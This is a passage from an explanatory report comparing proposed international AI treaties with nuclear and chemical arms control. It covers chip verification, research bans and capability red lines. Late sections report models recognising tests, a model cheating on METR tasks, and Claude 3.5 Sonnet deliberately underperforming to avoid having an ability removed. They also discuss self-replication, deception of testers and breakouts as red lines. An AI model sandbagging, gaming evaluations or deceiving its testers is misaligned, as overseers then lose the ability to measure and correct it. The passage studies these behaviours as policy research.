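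In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, which Syria's ambassador called the first destruction of chemical weapons material on Syrian soil in more than a decade (Infobae, *Siria comenzó a destruir armas químicas del régimen de Bashar al Asad*, 2026). The bombs were empty, and 19 of the 26 issues are still open (Defence24, *Assad’s chemical legacy*). In November the OPCW's Director-General commended Syria's cooperation, according to Syria's state news agency (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

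Inspectors in Syria could tell that the country's declarations were wrong, but for more than a decade they could not find what was missing. The threat of force achieved more than any inspection, because it led Syria to give up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that it might otherwise have used. The threat stopped working once Syria had handed over enough to avert an attack.

### What inspectors could check in a data centre

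The MIRI draft assumes that governments will lie about AI too. Article VII allows several kinds of checks on what chips are doing when inspectors already know about them. Article X covers undeclared work and relies on intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

| Method | What it is meant to establish | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspectors and cameras | The declared chips are there, and nobody has moved or reconnected them | Nuclear inspectors already do similar work |
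| Power and heat measurements | Roughly how much computing a site does | Usable for large sites, too coarse for small violations |
| Network measurements | Whether chips exchange data the way a large training run requires | Ordinary equipment exists, but rival governments would need versions they both trust |
| Re-running declared work | Whether the chips did what their owner reported | Researchers have worked out the principle, but no inspectorate uses it |
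| Mechanisms in the chips | Where a chip is, and what it has computed | Needs more research, and nobody knows how well it would work against a government |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whether anyone is running a secret project | Long established in other fields |

A building's power use can be measured from outside, sometimes without the owner's consent. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest converting a data centre's electricity use into an estimate of the operations it performs. They expect that, without further research, this would detect only large violations. A rough calculation supports this. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts. At half its maximum 8-bit speed, reaching the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations takes about 200 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling. A 10-megawatt data centre uses more than that in a day,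 and many data centres are far larger.

Inspectors could get a much more precise answer by re-running parts of the training. In a scheme the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, each chip occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the model weights it is working on. The developer keeps the data, the code and regular snapshots of the model. Inspectors pick two snapshots, re-run the training between them on a computer they trust, and check that the earlier snapshot leads to the later one. They then compare the snapshots with the chips' fingerprints.

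Inspectors would not have to repeat everything. If a share f of the declared work is false and they re-run n stretches chosen at random, their chance of hitting at least one false stretch is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the reported work is false, inspectors who repeat 59 randomly chosen stretches of it have a 95% chance of finding at least one false stretch. If only 1% is false, they need to repeat about 300. The 1% case matters because 1% of a year's work on 10,000 chips is enough for a forbidden run. These figures also assume that inspectors recognise every false stretch they repeat, which small rounding differences between computers make harder. Companies will also want proof that inspectors cannot copy their data.

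People can report what instruments miss, as the Syrian experts did. Wasil and colleagues point to the American financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. In 2016 three people exposed misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch and shared $83 million of a $415 million settlement. An engineer in an authoritarian country would take a much greater risk and might have no safe way to report anything. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors interview employees regularly and in person, so that talking to an inspector is not in itself suspicious.

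### How mature the methods are

No government has tried any of this against another government's AI projects. Wasil and colleagues assembled their ten methods from published research and informal interviews, and describe the result as a first step. They consider satellites, customs records and financial intelligence usable now, because states have long used them for other purposes. The methods built into chips may need more research, and their effectiveness in practice is unknown. Inspectors inside a data centre would most need these less mature methods. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect a forbidden training run.

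In 2023 Baker was cautiously optimistic, provided that engineers and governments prepared. He pointed out that every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their long-range ones. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), he and several colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features in the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people. Baker and his colleagues warned that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested under attack.

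Ben Harack and colleagues sounded more confident that year in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They concluded that states could verify many significant agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some would require large investments in equipment. The two reports are compatible, since engineers may be able to build a device that doesn't exist yet. But a government deciding whether to sign a treaty next year would have to rely on the equipment available then.

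As a fallback, the draft requires owners to switch off chips if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about how they are being used. Inspectors then confirm that the chips stay off. Today's technology makes it easy to verify that a chip is idle, but users of permitted AI services might lose access until engineers developed better ways to verify how chips are used.

### Training leaves no dust

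Inspectors in North Korea could reconstruct nuclear work done years earlier from the traces it left. Chips keep no such traces, so AI inspectors would need records made during the work, such as fingerprints from the chips, network logs and power readings. Nuclear inspectors can collect traces with a cotton wipe even at a site nobody had thought to monitor, but a logging device helps only if someone installed it beforehand.

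If inspectors find a trained model larger or more capable than any declared training run could have produced, they know that someone broke the rules. But they have to find it first, and a file that fits on a few disks is easier to hide than a contaminated building. Outside a monitored data centre, they would depend mostly on intelligence, procurement records and informants, the kinds of evidence that exposed Iraq's calutrons.

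Running a forbidden model would be harder to police than training one. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips over about two months. A copy can run on one or two eight-chip servers, which is few enough chips to go unmonitored under the draft. A large training run also needs its chips to exchange data constantly, so inspectors can look for that traffic or limit the speed of the connections. Each copy of a running model can work without a connection to the others, and its traffic looks like that of the permitted models that millions of people use.

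According to Scher and colleagues, monitoring starts with determining whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. The two have become harder to tell apart because developers now do much of their training by letting a model attempt problems, scoring its answers and adjusting the weights. The chips thus spend a large part of a training run running the model. Measurements of power and traffic will leave more cases in doubt than they would have a few years ago, and inspectors will have to settle more of them by re-running the work.

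### Inspections that come too late

Companies train their largest models over weeks or months, but a run that barely exceeds the draft's limit can be much shorter. Reaching 10²⁴ operations takes about 11,700 chip-days on H100s at half their maximum 8-bit speed. The table compares the time this takes with the intervals nuclear and chemical inspectors work to.

| H100s working together | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Comparable interval in arms control |
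|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Two yearly inventories of nuclear material |
| 390 | 30 days | The IAEA's goal for detecting the loss of plutonium metal |
| 5,850 | 2 days | Notice before a routine visit to a Schedule 2 chemical plant |
| 11,700 | 1 day | Usual notice for complementary access |

Periodic visits would be nearly useless at a large data centre because its owner could start and finish a forbidden run between two of them. The draft instead calls for continuous monitoring by inspectors on site. The IAEA has come close to this at only a few plants, such as Rokkasho.

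Secret sites are the greater worry. A hidden cluster of 390 chips could cross the limit within a month, and Scher and colleagues are not sure that intelligence agencies could find clusters of even 1,000. Training a model much larger than those already in use would take more chips or more time, and either would give other governments a better chance of noticing. A project needing 10²⁶ operations would take over eight years on 390 chips, though faster chips and better algorithms would shorten that.

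### Responding to a violation

Governments that discover a secret training project would probably begin with pressure. Scher and colleagues list sanctions and visa bans, and members could also refuse to sell the country chips. These measures carry little risk of war, and a chip embargo would hurt more each year as existing chips wore out or became outdated. But they work slowly, if at all. North Korea has developed its arsenal under UN sanctions for two decades. A country months away from a system it believed would make it dominant could expect to finish before the sanctions did much damage.

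Article XII of the draft therefore allows what it calls protective actions. If there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, parties may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy the data centre. The article also applies to countries outside the agreement. Force is meant to be a last resort, after trade restrictions and an appeal to the Security Council, unless there is no time for those steps. The draft justifies this as self-defence, on the grounds that superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone.

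The legal objection is that the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an attack. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of countries that never joined it. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel for bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor, although Israel claimed self-defence. The treaty's drafters could answer that the Charter was written in 1945, without a machine that might kill everyone in mind. But Article XII requires only credible evidence, and governments have been badly wrong about weapons programmes, as they were before the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

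The record of such strikes is mixed. After the strike on Osirak, Iraq put far more people and money into secret enrichment, the programme that inspectors uncovered ten years later. Historians disagree, though, about how determined Iraq had been to build a bomb before the attack. In 2007 Israel destroyed a nearly finished reactor in eastern Syria, and nobody has found evidence that Syria tried to replace it. Both targets were single buildings that could not be moved and took years to build. A data centre is also a building, but the attacker would have to destroy the model's weights as well, and the developer may have copies elsewhere.

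In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues say they think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace without a treaty, a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one power sought dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would feel threatened enough to disrupt the project, first by covertly spoiling its training runs, then by open cyberattacks, and finally by bombing data centres. Every power knows this, so none should expect to succeed. They want governments to make the threat safer by agreeing on which projects would provoke sabotage and by building large data centres away from cities.

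This has an advantage over Article XII because it does not require the United States and China to agree to anything. The main objection is that a country would have to carry out its threat before the danger is visible. Under nuclear deterrence, a country retaliates after an obvious attack. Here it would have to decide, from intelligence about someone else's computers, that a project had gone too far. That is hard to judge because AI has no equivalent of critical mass, and even the developer may not know what its next model will do. A country might wait too long for clear evidence, or act on weak evidence and bomb a nuclear power over a system that posed little danger.

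## Restricting research and knowledge

Bombing a data centre would leave its engineers' knowledge intact, so the MIRI draft restricts research as well as chips and training runs. The nuclear and chemical treaties offer little precedent for this because they leave most knowledge unrestricted.

### What the treaties leave free

In Article II of the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" them, but the treaty doesn't define manufacture. William Foster, the American arms control chief, told the Senate in 1968 that it would include building a prototype bomb or making parts useful only in a bomb. Lawyers still disagree about whether a country may do design calculations. Safeguards don't settle the matter, because inspectors track nuclear material and design calculations don't involve any. Article IV even commits parties to share knowledge that includes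 much of the physics and chemistry a weapons programme needs.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans developing chemical weapons as well as making them, so a team working on a better way to spray sarin over troops breaks the treaty before it has produced anything. But the ban depends on purpose. Chemists may study how poisons work, invent new pesticides and, within the limits on Schedule 1 chemicals, make nerve agents to test protective gear. The treaty has no rule about publishing. Mirzayanov, the chemist who exposed the Novichok programme, included the agents' structures in a memoir years before the Salisbury poisoning.

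### American secrecy laws

The stricter rules on knowledge come from national law, and the best-known ones are American. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how physicists began the secrecy themselves, when Leo Szilard and others withheld papers from 1940 to keep them from Nazi Germany. One paper reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Historians disagree about how much the secrecy mattered, since Germany put far fewer resources into a bomb than the United States did.

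Congress made secrecy the default in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act created a category, Restricted Data, covering "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" as well as the production of fissile material and its use for power. Such information is "born secret", meaning that it is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a government document. It stays restricted unless officials decide that publishing it would do no harm. Congress loosened the rules in 1954 so that companies could build nuclear power stations.

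The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept many details of nuclear weapons out of print, but it came too late to stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, from giving the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet test, in 1949, used a close copy. The act also shut out Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb, until 1958. Mark and Scher suggest that secrecy may have indirectly helped to keep nuclear weapons from terrorist groups, none of which is known to have one.

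The shortage of fissile material has probably done more than secrecy to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment in which a few young physicists with no weapons experience tried to design a bomb from public sources. By 1967 they had a plutonium design that experts thought would probably work, but they had no plutonium to build it with.

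In 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, tested the law by planning to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. The government sued, and a federal judge blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom but wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war. That September a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, so the government dropped the case and the magazine ran the article. The lawsuit had delayed publication by about half a year and made the article famous. No higher court ever ruled on whether born secrecy is constitutional.

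Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, American officials can also forbid inventors to disclose or use inventions they have tried to patent. About 6,000 such orders are in force. The economist Daniel Gross studied an earlier version of the policy, under which the Patent Office put some 11,000 applications under secrecy during the Second World War. He found that it kept sensitive technology out of public view but also held back commercial use and later inventions that would have built on that technology. Secrecy orders affect only people who apply for a patent, so they would not stop an AI researcher from posting a new training method online or keeping it as a trade secret.

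### Encryption as a munition

For decades the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. American companies therefore sold weaker versions abroad. In 1995 a French student broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's browser in eight days, using about 120 computers. Much software continued to support the weaker encryption, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still force many websites to use it.

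American export controls probably kept strong encryption out of many foreign products for some years, which would have helped American intelligence agencies. But they couldn't contain the ideas. In 1995 MIT Press printed the source code of PGP, a free encryption program, as a book, because books needed no export licence. The government moved commercial encryption to milder rules in 1996 and dropped most restrictions in January 2000, after software companies had complained for years that they were losing foreign customers.

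The US government was also losing in court. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle without registering as an arms exporter. A district court agreed with him in 1996 that source code can be speech, as did an appeals panel in 1999. Mark and Scher stress that the case isn't binding precedent. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the new export rules came out before the rehearing. In 2000, another appeals court did hold that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that judges should also weigh what the code can do.

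### Why a limit on chips is not enough

A fixed limit on computing becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues worry about steady progress, sudden jumps, and a quite different approach to AI that needs far less computing. They take people's ability to learn from much less data than today's models as a sign that far more efficient methods exist.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined whether a cap on computing would at least slow this research. He catalogued 36 improvements to training methods used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing each took to develop. Half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap equal to the total computing used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier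 AI Research*, puts that total at around 10²¹ operations. This is a tenth of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold, and 16 unmonitored H100s could perform it in about 18 hours.

Barnett counts every improvement equally, though some matter far more than others. Scher notes that many ideas that work well in small experiments work less well in large ones, so researchers need more computing to find out which are useful. Barnett also found that the computing requirements of the more compute-intensive improvements double every year. A compute cap would therefore hinder some of the most valuable research, but a great deal of research could continue under it.

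### Articles VIII and IX

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computing it needs
- methods for training across many scattered sites or for evading the compute thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
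- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A Research Controls division, with a representative from each country, would classify this research as *controlled* or *banned*. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent banned research, and nobody could fund, teach, publish or host it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

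The draft's list of approved training techniques would help enforce the ban. If inspectors reviewing a medium-sized training run found an unlisted method, they would have evidence that someone had done restricted research. A developer could still use the method on hidden chips, but not in the large data centres where it would be most useful.

Article IX would require each country to have an agency that stays in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, punishes violations and takes reports from people who accidentally discover something banned. The United States and China would interview researchers, possibly with an official from the researcher's own country present to watch for misconduct. They would also place auditors inside selected organisations, such as former AI companies. The division could monitor where researchers work.

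*Article VIII*, a version on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, is broader than the MIRI draft. It restricts any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would make AI more capable or more efficient, even if the improvement is small or does not lead toward superintelligence. It also covers all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, while the MIRI draft covers such research only if it seems likely to lead to superintelligence.

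### How many people matter

The case for thinking that governments could enforce this begins with how few people work at the frontier. Scher and colleagues give these estimates:

| Group | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI development | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| Attendees of the top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million |
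| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 is a rough estimate. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors listed for six well-known models, which came to 2,708, and allowed for companies that publish no such lists. Governments that already vet millions of people for security clearances could easily keep track of 5,000, or even 70,000.

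It is less clear that these are the right people to watch. If half the improvements need only one eight-chip server, a capable university group could make the next one. Companies are also automating AI research. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. People can copy such a system at will, and a small one may run on a home computer, so it would be much harder to find than a human researcher. But fewer people would object to intrusive monitoring of software than of humans.

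Most researchers would presumably obey the law, and investors would leave. Scher guesses informally that effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, ten years at 10% would bring as much improvement as one year did before the ban. Progress would probably fall by less, because the last researchers to join a crowded field usually add less than the first. Even so, an imperfectly enforced ban could delay progress by years.

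### Paying scientists to do something else

Scher and colleagues propose combining penalties with incentives, and cite the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) as a precedent. When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of its weapons scientists lost most of their income, and Western governments feared that Iran, Iraq or North Korea would hire them. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the centre in Moscow, and from 1994 it paid weapons scientists to work on civilian projects. It eventually supported tens of thousands of people. Russia left in 2015 and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

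Some evidence suggests that the money helped. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed about 600 Russian scientists for a study published in 2005. Roughly a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea or Iran, but those with Western grants were less willing. Survey answers are weaker evidence than actual job offers. The payments also did not always reach the intended people. In 2007, American auditors reviewed projects under a similar American programme and found that more than half the scientists in them claimed no experience with weapons of mass destruction.

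AI researchers would cost more to pay than Soviet weapons scientists did. Paying 5,000 of them a million dollars a year each would cost $5 billion a year, and the best-paid already earn many millions. Governments could afford it if they believed the danger was real. But money might persuade fewer AI researchers. Soviet scientists had lost their employer and mostly wanted to feed their families, while many AI researchers believe their work will do enormous good and would blame the ban for preventing it.

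### Published methods and free speech

AI researchers have published most of the methods behind today's models, and no agreement could recall those papers, so the ban would have to stop new ideas. *Why a research ban?*, another page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, concedes that no law can prevent scientists from thinking about the subject. Companies keep some recent methods secret. Scher wants them to guard these secrets better, but he points out that they are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect. An engineer who changes jobs can remember one and use it at the new company.

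In the United States, a ban on publishing would raise First Amendment problems. Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before it happens. Courts presume such restraints are unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. In 1979, a judge accepted such an argument about the hydrogen bomb. The argument would be harder to make about a paper on training efficiency, because experts disagree over whether superintelligence is years or decades away. A treaty would not solve this problem, because the Supreme Court has said treaties cannot override constitutional rights.

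Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training, which people write and discuss, but not model weights, which no one reads. Research in a company may also get less protection than research in a university. The government could more easily defend a ban on running experiments, since that looks more like conduct than speech, but Article VIII also forbids teaching and publishing.

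### Where general research begins

Even skilled inspectors could not reliably tell which applied research to exempt, because methods developed for one task can later prove useful for general-purpose AI. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. An official reading the paper at the time might well have classified it as translation research and exempted it. Modern language models also depend on residual connections, a technique that researchers developed in 2015 to recognise objects in photographs.

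Safety research raises the same difficulty. The draft would keep its restrictions until scientists know how to make superintelligence safe, so that research must continue. But researchers interested in safety helped to develop the training of models on human judgements of their answers, which did much to turn language models into popular products. A division that banned all research of this kind would also ban some of the work needed before the restrictions could be lifted.

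Scher and colleagues would leave such decisions to the Research Controls division. Soon after they published the draft, a reader asked how anyone would draw the line, and a co-author replied that they did not have good answers about the details of Article VIII. The reader had suggested banning any system that still works well when other researchers copy it into a different field. That rule would have covered the transformer, but only after someone had tried copying it.

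### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher's paper of June 2026 is the most detailed follow-up so far. It lists 28 measures that could help governments verify or enforce a research ban, but deliberately leaves open which research to ban. As of September 2026, the MIRI Technical Governance Team's blog had no post devoted to that question either.

Scher rates whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering as the best ways to detect secret projects. He also suggests sting operations, in which agents pose as recruiters for an illegal project to see who accepts. He lists lie detectors too, but acknowledges that scientists have not found them reliable for screening. Known AI organisations would register their research plans in advance and submit results before publication. Auditors could work inside them full time, as American nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978. He thinks the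 most promising tool for monitoring these organisations is an AI system that reads all their code and reports only likely violations, so that human inspectors don't see trade secrets. Inspectors would first have to make sure that nobody could fool it.

The biggest gap in verifying a research ban is a secret data centre, because researchers could use it both to test ideas and to run AI systems that think up new ones. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s. He is uncertain how easy a ban would be to verify overall, and he warns that governments could misuse some of the monitoring tools for political repression. That risk is considerable, because a state that reads researchers' code, monitors their work computers and approves their papers has most of what it needs to control science it dislikes for other reasons.

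### Research bans aimed at single countries

The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite for Article VIII are mostly American laws, and some of the others fit badly. After the Second World War, the United States recruited German rocket engineers to build rockets, not to stop their work. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed not to do certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. This restricted research, but it was voluntary, and the authorities relaxed most of the resulting rules within a few years as the fears faded.

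International bans on weapons research have applied to particular countries. In 1946 the Allies prohibited applied nuclear physics in occupied Germany. In 1991 the Security Council barred Iraq from nuclear weapons research. The 2015 deal with Iran barred it from using computer models to simulate nuclear explosions and limited its research on better centrifuges. The ban on simulations is the closest match to Article VIII, since it covered work someone could do at a desk. It was also difficult to enforce. In 2017 the head of the IAEA said his agency's tools for checking that part of the deal were limited.

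No arms-control treaty has made all its members, including the most powerful, give up a whole line of research in a commercial field. Research therefore has the least precedent in such treaties of all the steps toward superintelligence that the MIRI draft restricts. The draft also depends on its research ban more than nuclear controls ever depended on secrecy. The physicists at Livermore could design a bomb, but even a better design would not have let them build one from ordinary metal instead of plutonium. A better training method, however, reduces the number of chips a developer needs, so any research that escaped the ban would also weaken the limits on chips.

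## Treating AI capabilities as the controlled precursors

Limits on chips, training runs and research apply to what goes into an AI system. If better methods can get around them, a treaty could also limit what the finished system can do. It would name abilities that bring a system close to superintelligence and restrict any model that has them, however little computing the model took to train.

### Who has proposed which abilities

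Hernandez suggests in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* that a ban could name self-copying, deception and the ability to acquire resources on a large scale, though she offers these only as illustrations.

Chinese and Western scientists had written a longer list in Beijing in March 2024, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), whose founders include the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines. No AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, unduly increase its own power, or substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. No AI should be able to carry out cyberattacks that cause serious losses, or to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about any of the other four red lines.

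In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. The call leaves the choice of lines to governments, but its organisers' examples include AI that replicates itself without authorisation and the uncontrolled release of AI agents for cyberattacks. One critic objected that hardly any of the examples has a threshold clear enough for an official to know when someone has crossed it.

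ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, proposed in *A Narrow Path* (2024) that no AI should improve other AIs. It has since written the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the UK Parliament in September 2026. A May 2026 draft divides precursors into resources (chiefly computing power), skills and "accelerants". The skills are cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing high-risk technology such as weapons. The only accelerant so far is automated AI research. Bills of this type very rarely become law, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The government will not support this one, though it is exploring narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

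| Ability | Named by | How it is supposed to lead to superintelligence | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | IDAIS, *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI | The system designs a more capable successor | Direct, but of unknown size |
| Self-replication | Hernandez, IDAIS | Copies spread to computers where nobody can switch them off | Weak for making AI smarter, stronger for losing control of it |
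| Acquiring resources | Hernandez, IDAIS (as power seeking), ControlAI | The system pays for more computing | Weak while companies already spend billions on it |
| Deception | Hernandez, IDAIS | The system hides its other abilities from testers | Indirect, because it works by defeating inspection |
| Cyberattack | IDAIS, ControlAI | The system breaks out of its test environment, or steals money, computing or model weights | Indirect, but such breakouts have happened |

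### Ingredients and warning signs

Of the five abilities in the table, only automated AI research goes into making more capable AI the way a chemical precursor goes into making a weapon. An AI that writes better training code contributes directly to its successor. Breaking into a bank doesn't make an AI any smarter, and skill at hacking is mostly a sign that the developer has built a generally capable system.

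ControlAI comes close to admitting this in its bill, which defines a precursor skill as one in which greater proficiency is "reasonably regarded as indicative of proximity" to superintelligence. Controlling an indicator is worthwhile only if developers can't remove it while leaving the danger in place. The bill would require developers to filter their training data and avoid rewarding behaviour that builds the listed skills. A developer might comply and end up with a model that was bad at hacking but just as good at everything else. The model would be safer because it would be less able to break out, but the regulator would have made hacking skill an unreliable indicator of how close the model was to superintelligence.

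ControlAI anticipates part of this problem and would also require developers to manage unlisted abilities that are likely to transfer to the listed ones. Programming skill transfers readily to hacking, so this requirement could cover ordinary coding assistants, which are among the most widely used AI products.

In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would create a federal agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. The nuclear equivalent is diluting enriched uranium, which inspectors can verify and which takes a lot of work to undo. Removing an ability from a model is easier to reverse. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger tested methods for making models forget facts. By retraining the models on related facts, they recovered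 88% of the original accuracy on facts not used in the retraining.

IDAIS defines deception as misleading designers or regulators about the other red lines, so it is more like tampering with an inspector's seal than enriching uranium. It belongs in any capability regime because every other test depends on the system not deceiving its testers. Self-replication also matters mainly in combination with other capabilities. A thousand copies of a system are not very worrying unless the system is an excellent researcher, in which case they might get a lot done.

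Governments might want to control AI's cyberattack skills whatever they think about superintelligence. Scientists at the latest of the dialogues, in London in 2026, focused on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports their warning that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. This warning is a good reason for a rule, but it is separate from the claim that hacking leads to superintelligence.

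### Thresholds that companies have set

AI companies already restrict some models based on what they can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for each type of danger it tracks. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI promises to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet its Critical standard.

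In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the company's highest threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, as it explained in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing the model. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities. OpenAI therefore responded to the crossing of its highest threshold with safeguards and restricted access rather than a ban, much as a plutonium store is kept under guard.

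This is a reasonable response if the safeguards hold. But OpenAI set the threshold, decided when Astra had crossed it and judged whether the safeguards were good enough, and nuclear operators are not allowed to do all three. An outside regulator would also find it hard to keep up, since OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity only seven months earlier.

For AI research, Anthropic tests whether AI has doubled the pace of AI development for a sustained period. OpenAI's Critical level is higher. It requires either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or several months of developing new generations of models five times as fast as in 2024. A sustained threefold speed-up would pass Anthropic's threshold but might not reach OpenAI's.

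These thresholds are commitments that companies can change. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped the pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and would now continue development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but lets them choose and revise the thresholds.

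### Weighing an ability

Two laboratories that weigh the same piece of plutonium will get almost the same answer. One of the best-known measures of general AI ability, produced by the testing nonprofit METR, is far less precise. METR gives a model programming and research tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person. The model's "time horizon" is the task length, measured in that human time, at which it succeeds half the time.

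In June 2026 METR published three time-horizon estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. The model sometimes cheated, and the estimates differ in how METR scored the cheating. The highest is about 24 times the lowest. A scale with that much error could not distinguish 8 kg of plutonium from 190 kg. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that time horizons double about every four months. At that rate, the gap between the estimates equals about eighteen months of progress. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

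Longer and better tasks would narrow the range, but they would help less with a model that recognises when it is being tested. Needham and colleagues studied this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by showing models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

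A model that recognises a test may also have a reason to fail it. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues gave several models an arithmetic test and access to a document stating that developers would remove the arithmetic ability of any model scoring above 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. The set-up was artificial, and the researchers caught the drop because they already knew what the model could do. But a treaty with capability thresholds would create the same incentive in a real setting, for the developer as well as the model.

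Even an honest test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. It shows what the model could do with the instructions and tools it had that day, and someone may get it to do more next month. Nuclear material accountants also face large errors, but they can estimate the size of those errors. A tester who fails to find an ability has no comparable estimate of how much the test might have missed.

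AI capabilities also differ from uranium in when they can be detected. Inspectors can identify weapons-grade uranium before anyone builds a bomb from it, but a model's abilities show only after training, so inspectors enforcing a capability limit would tend to find a prohibited model after someone has made it.

### Setting the limit low

Supporters of red lines reply that a threshold can be useful even if it is imprecise and somewhat arbitrary. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear power stations set a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe, and having a limit would still make sense if it were ten times higher or lower. The IAEA's significant quantity is also a chosen figure. If measurement is poor, the regulator can leave a safety margin.

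This is a fair reply, but the margin could bring models in everyday use under the controls. Suppose a regulator believed that models become dangerous when they can do tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. If readings might be too low by a factor of 24, the regulator would have to act at about 7 hours. Even the lowest of the three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol is above that, so the rule would already cover a model that OpenAI sells for everyday work.

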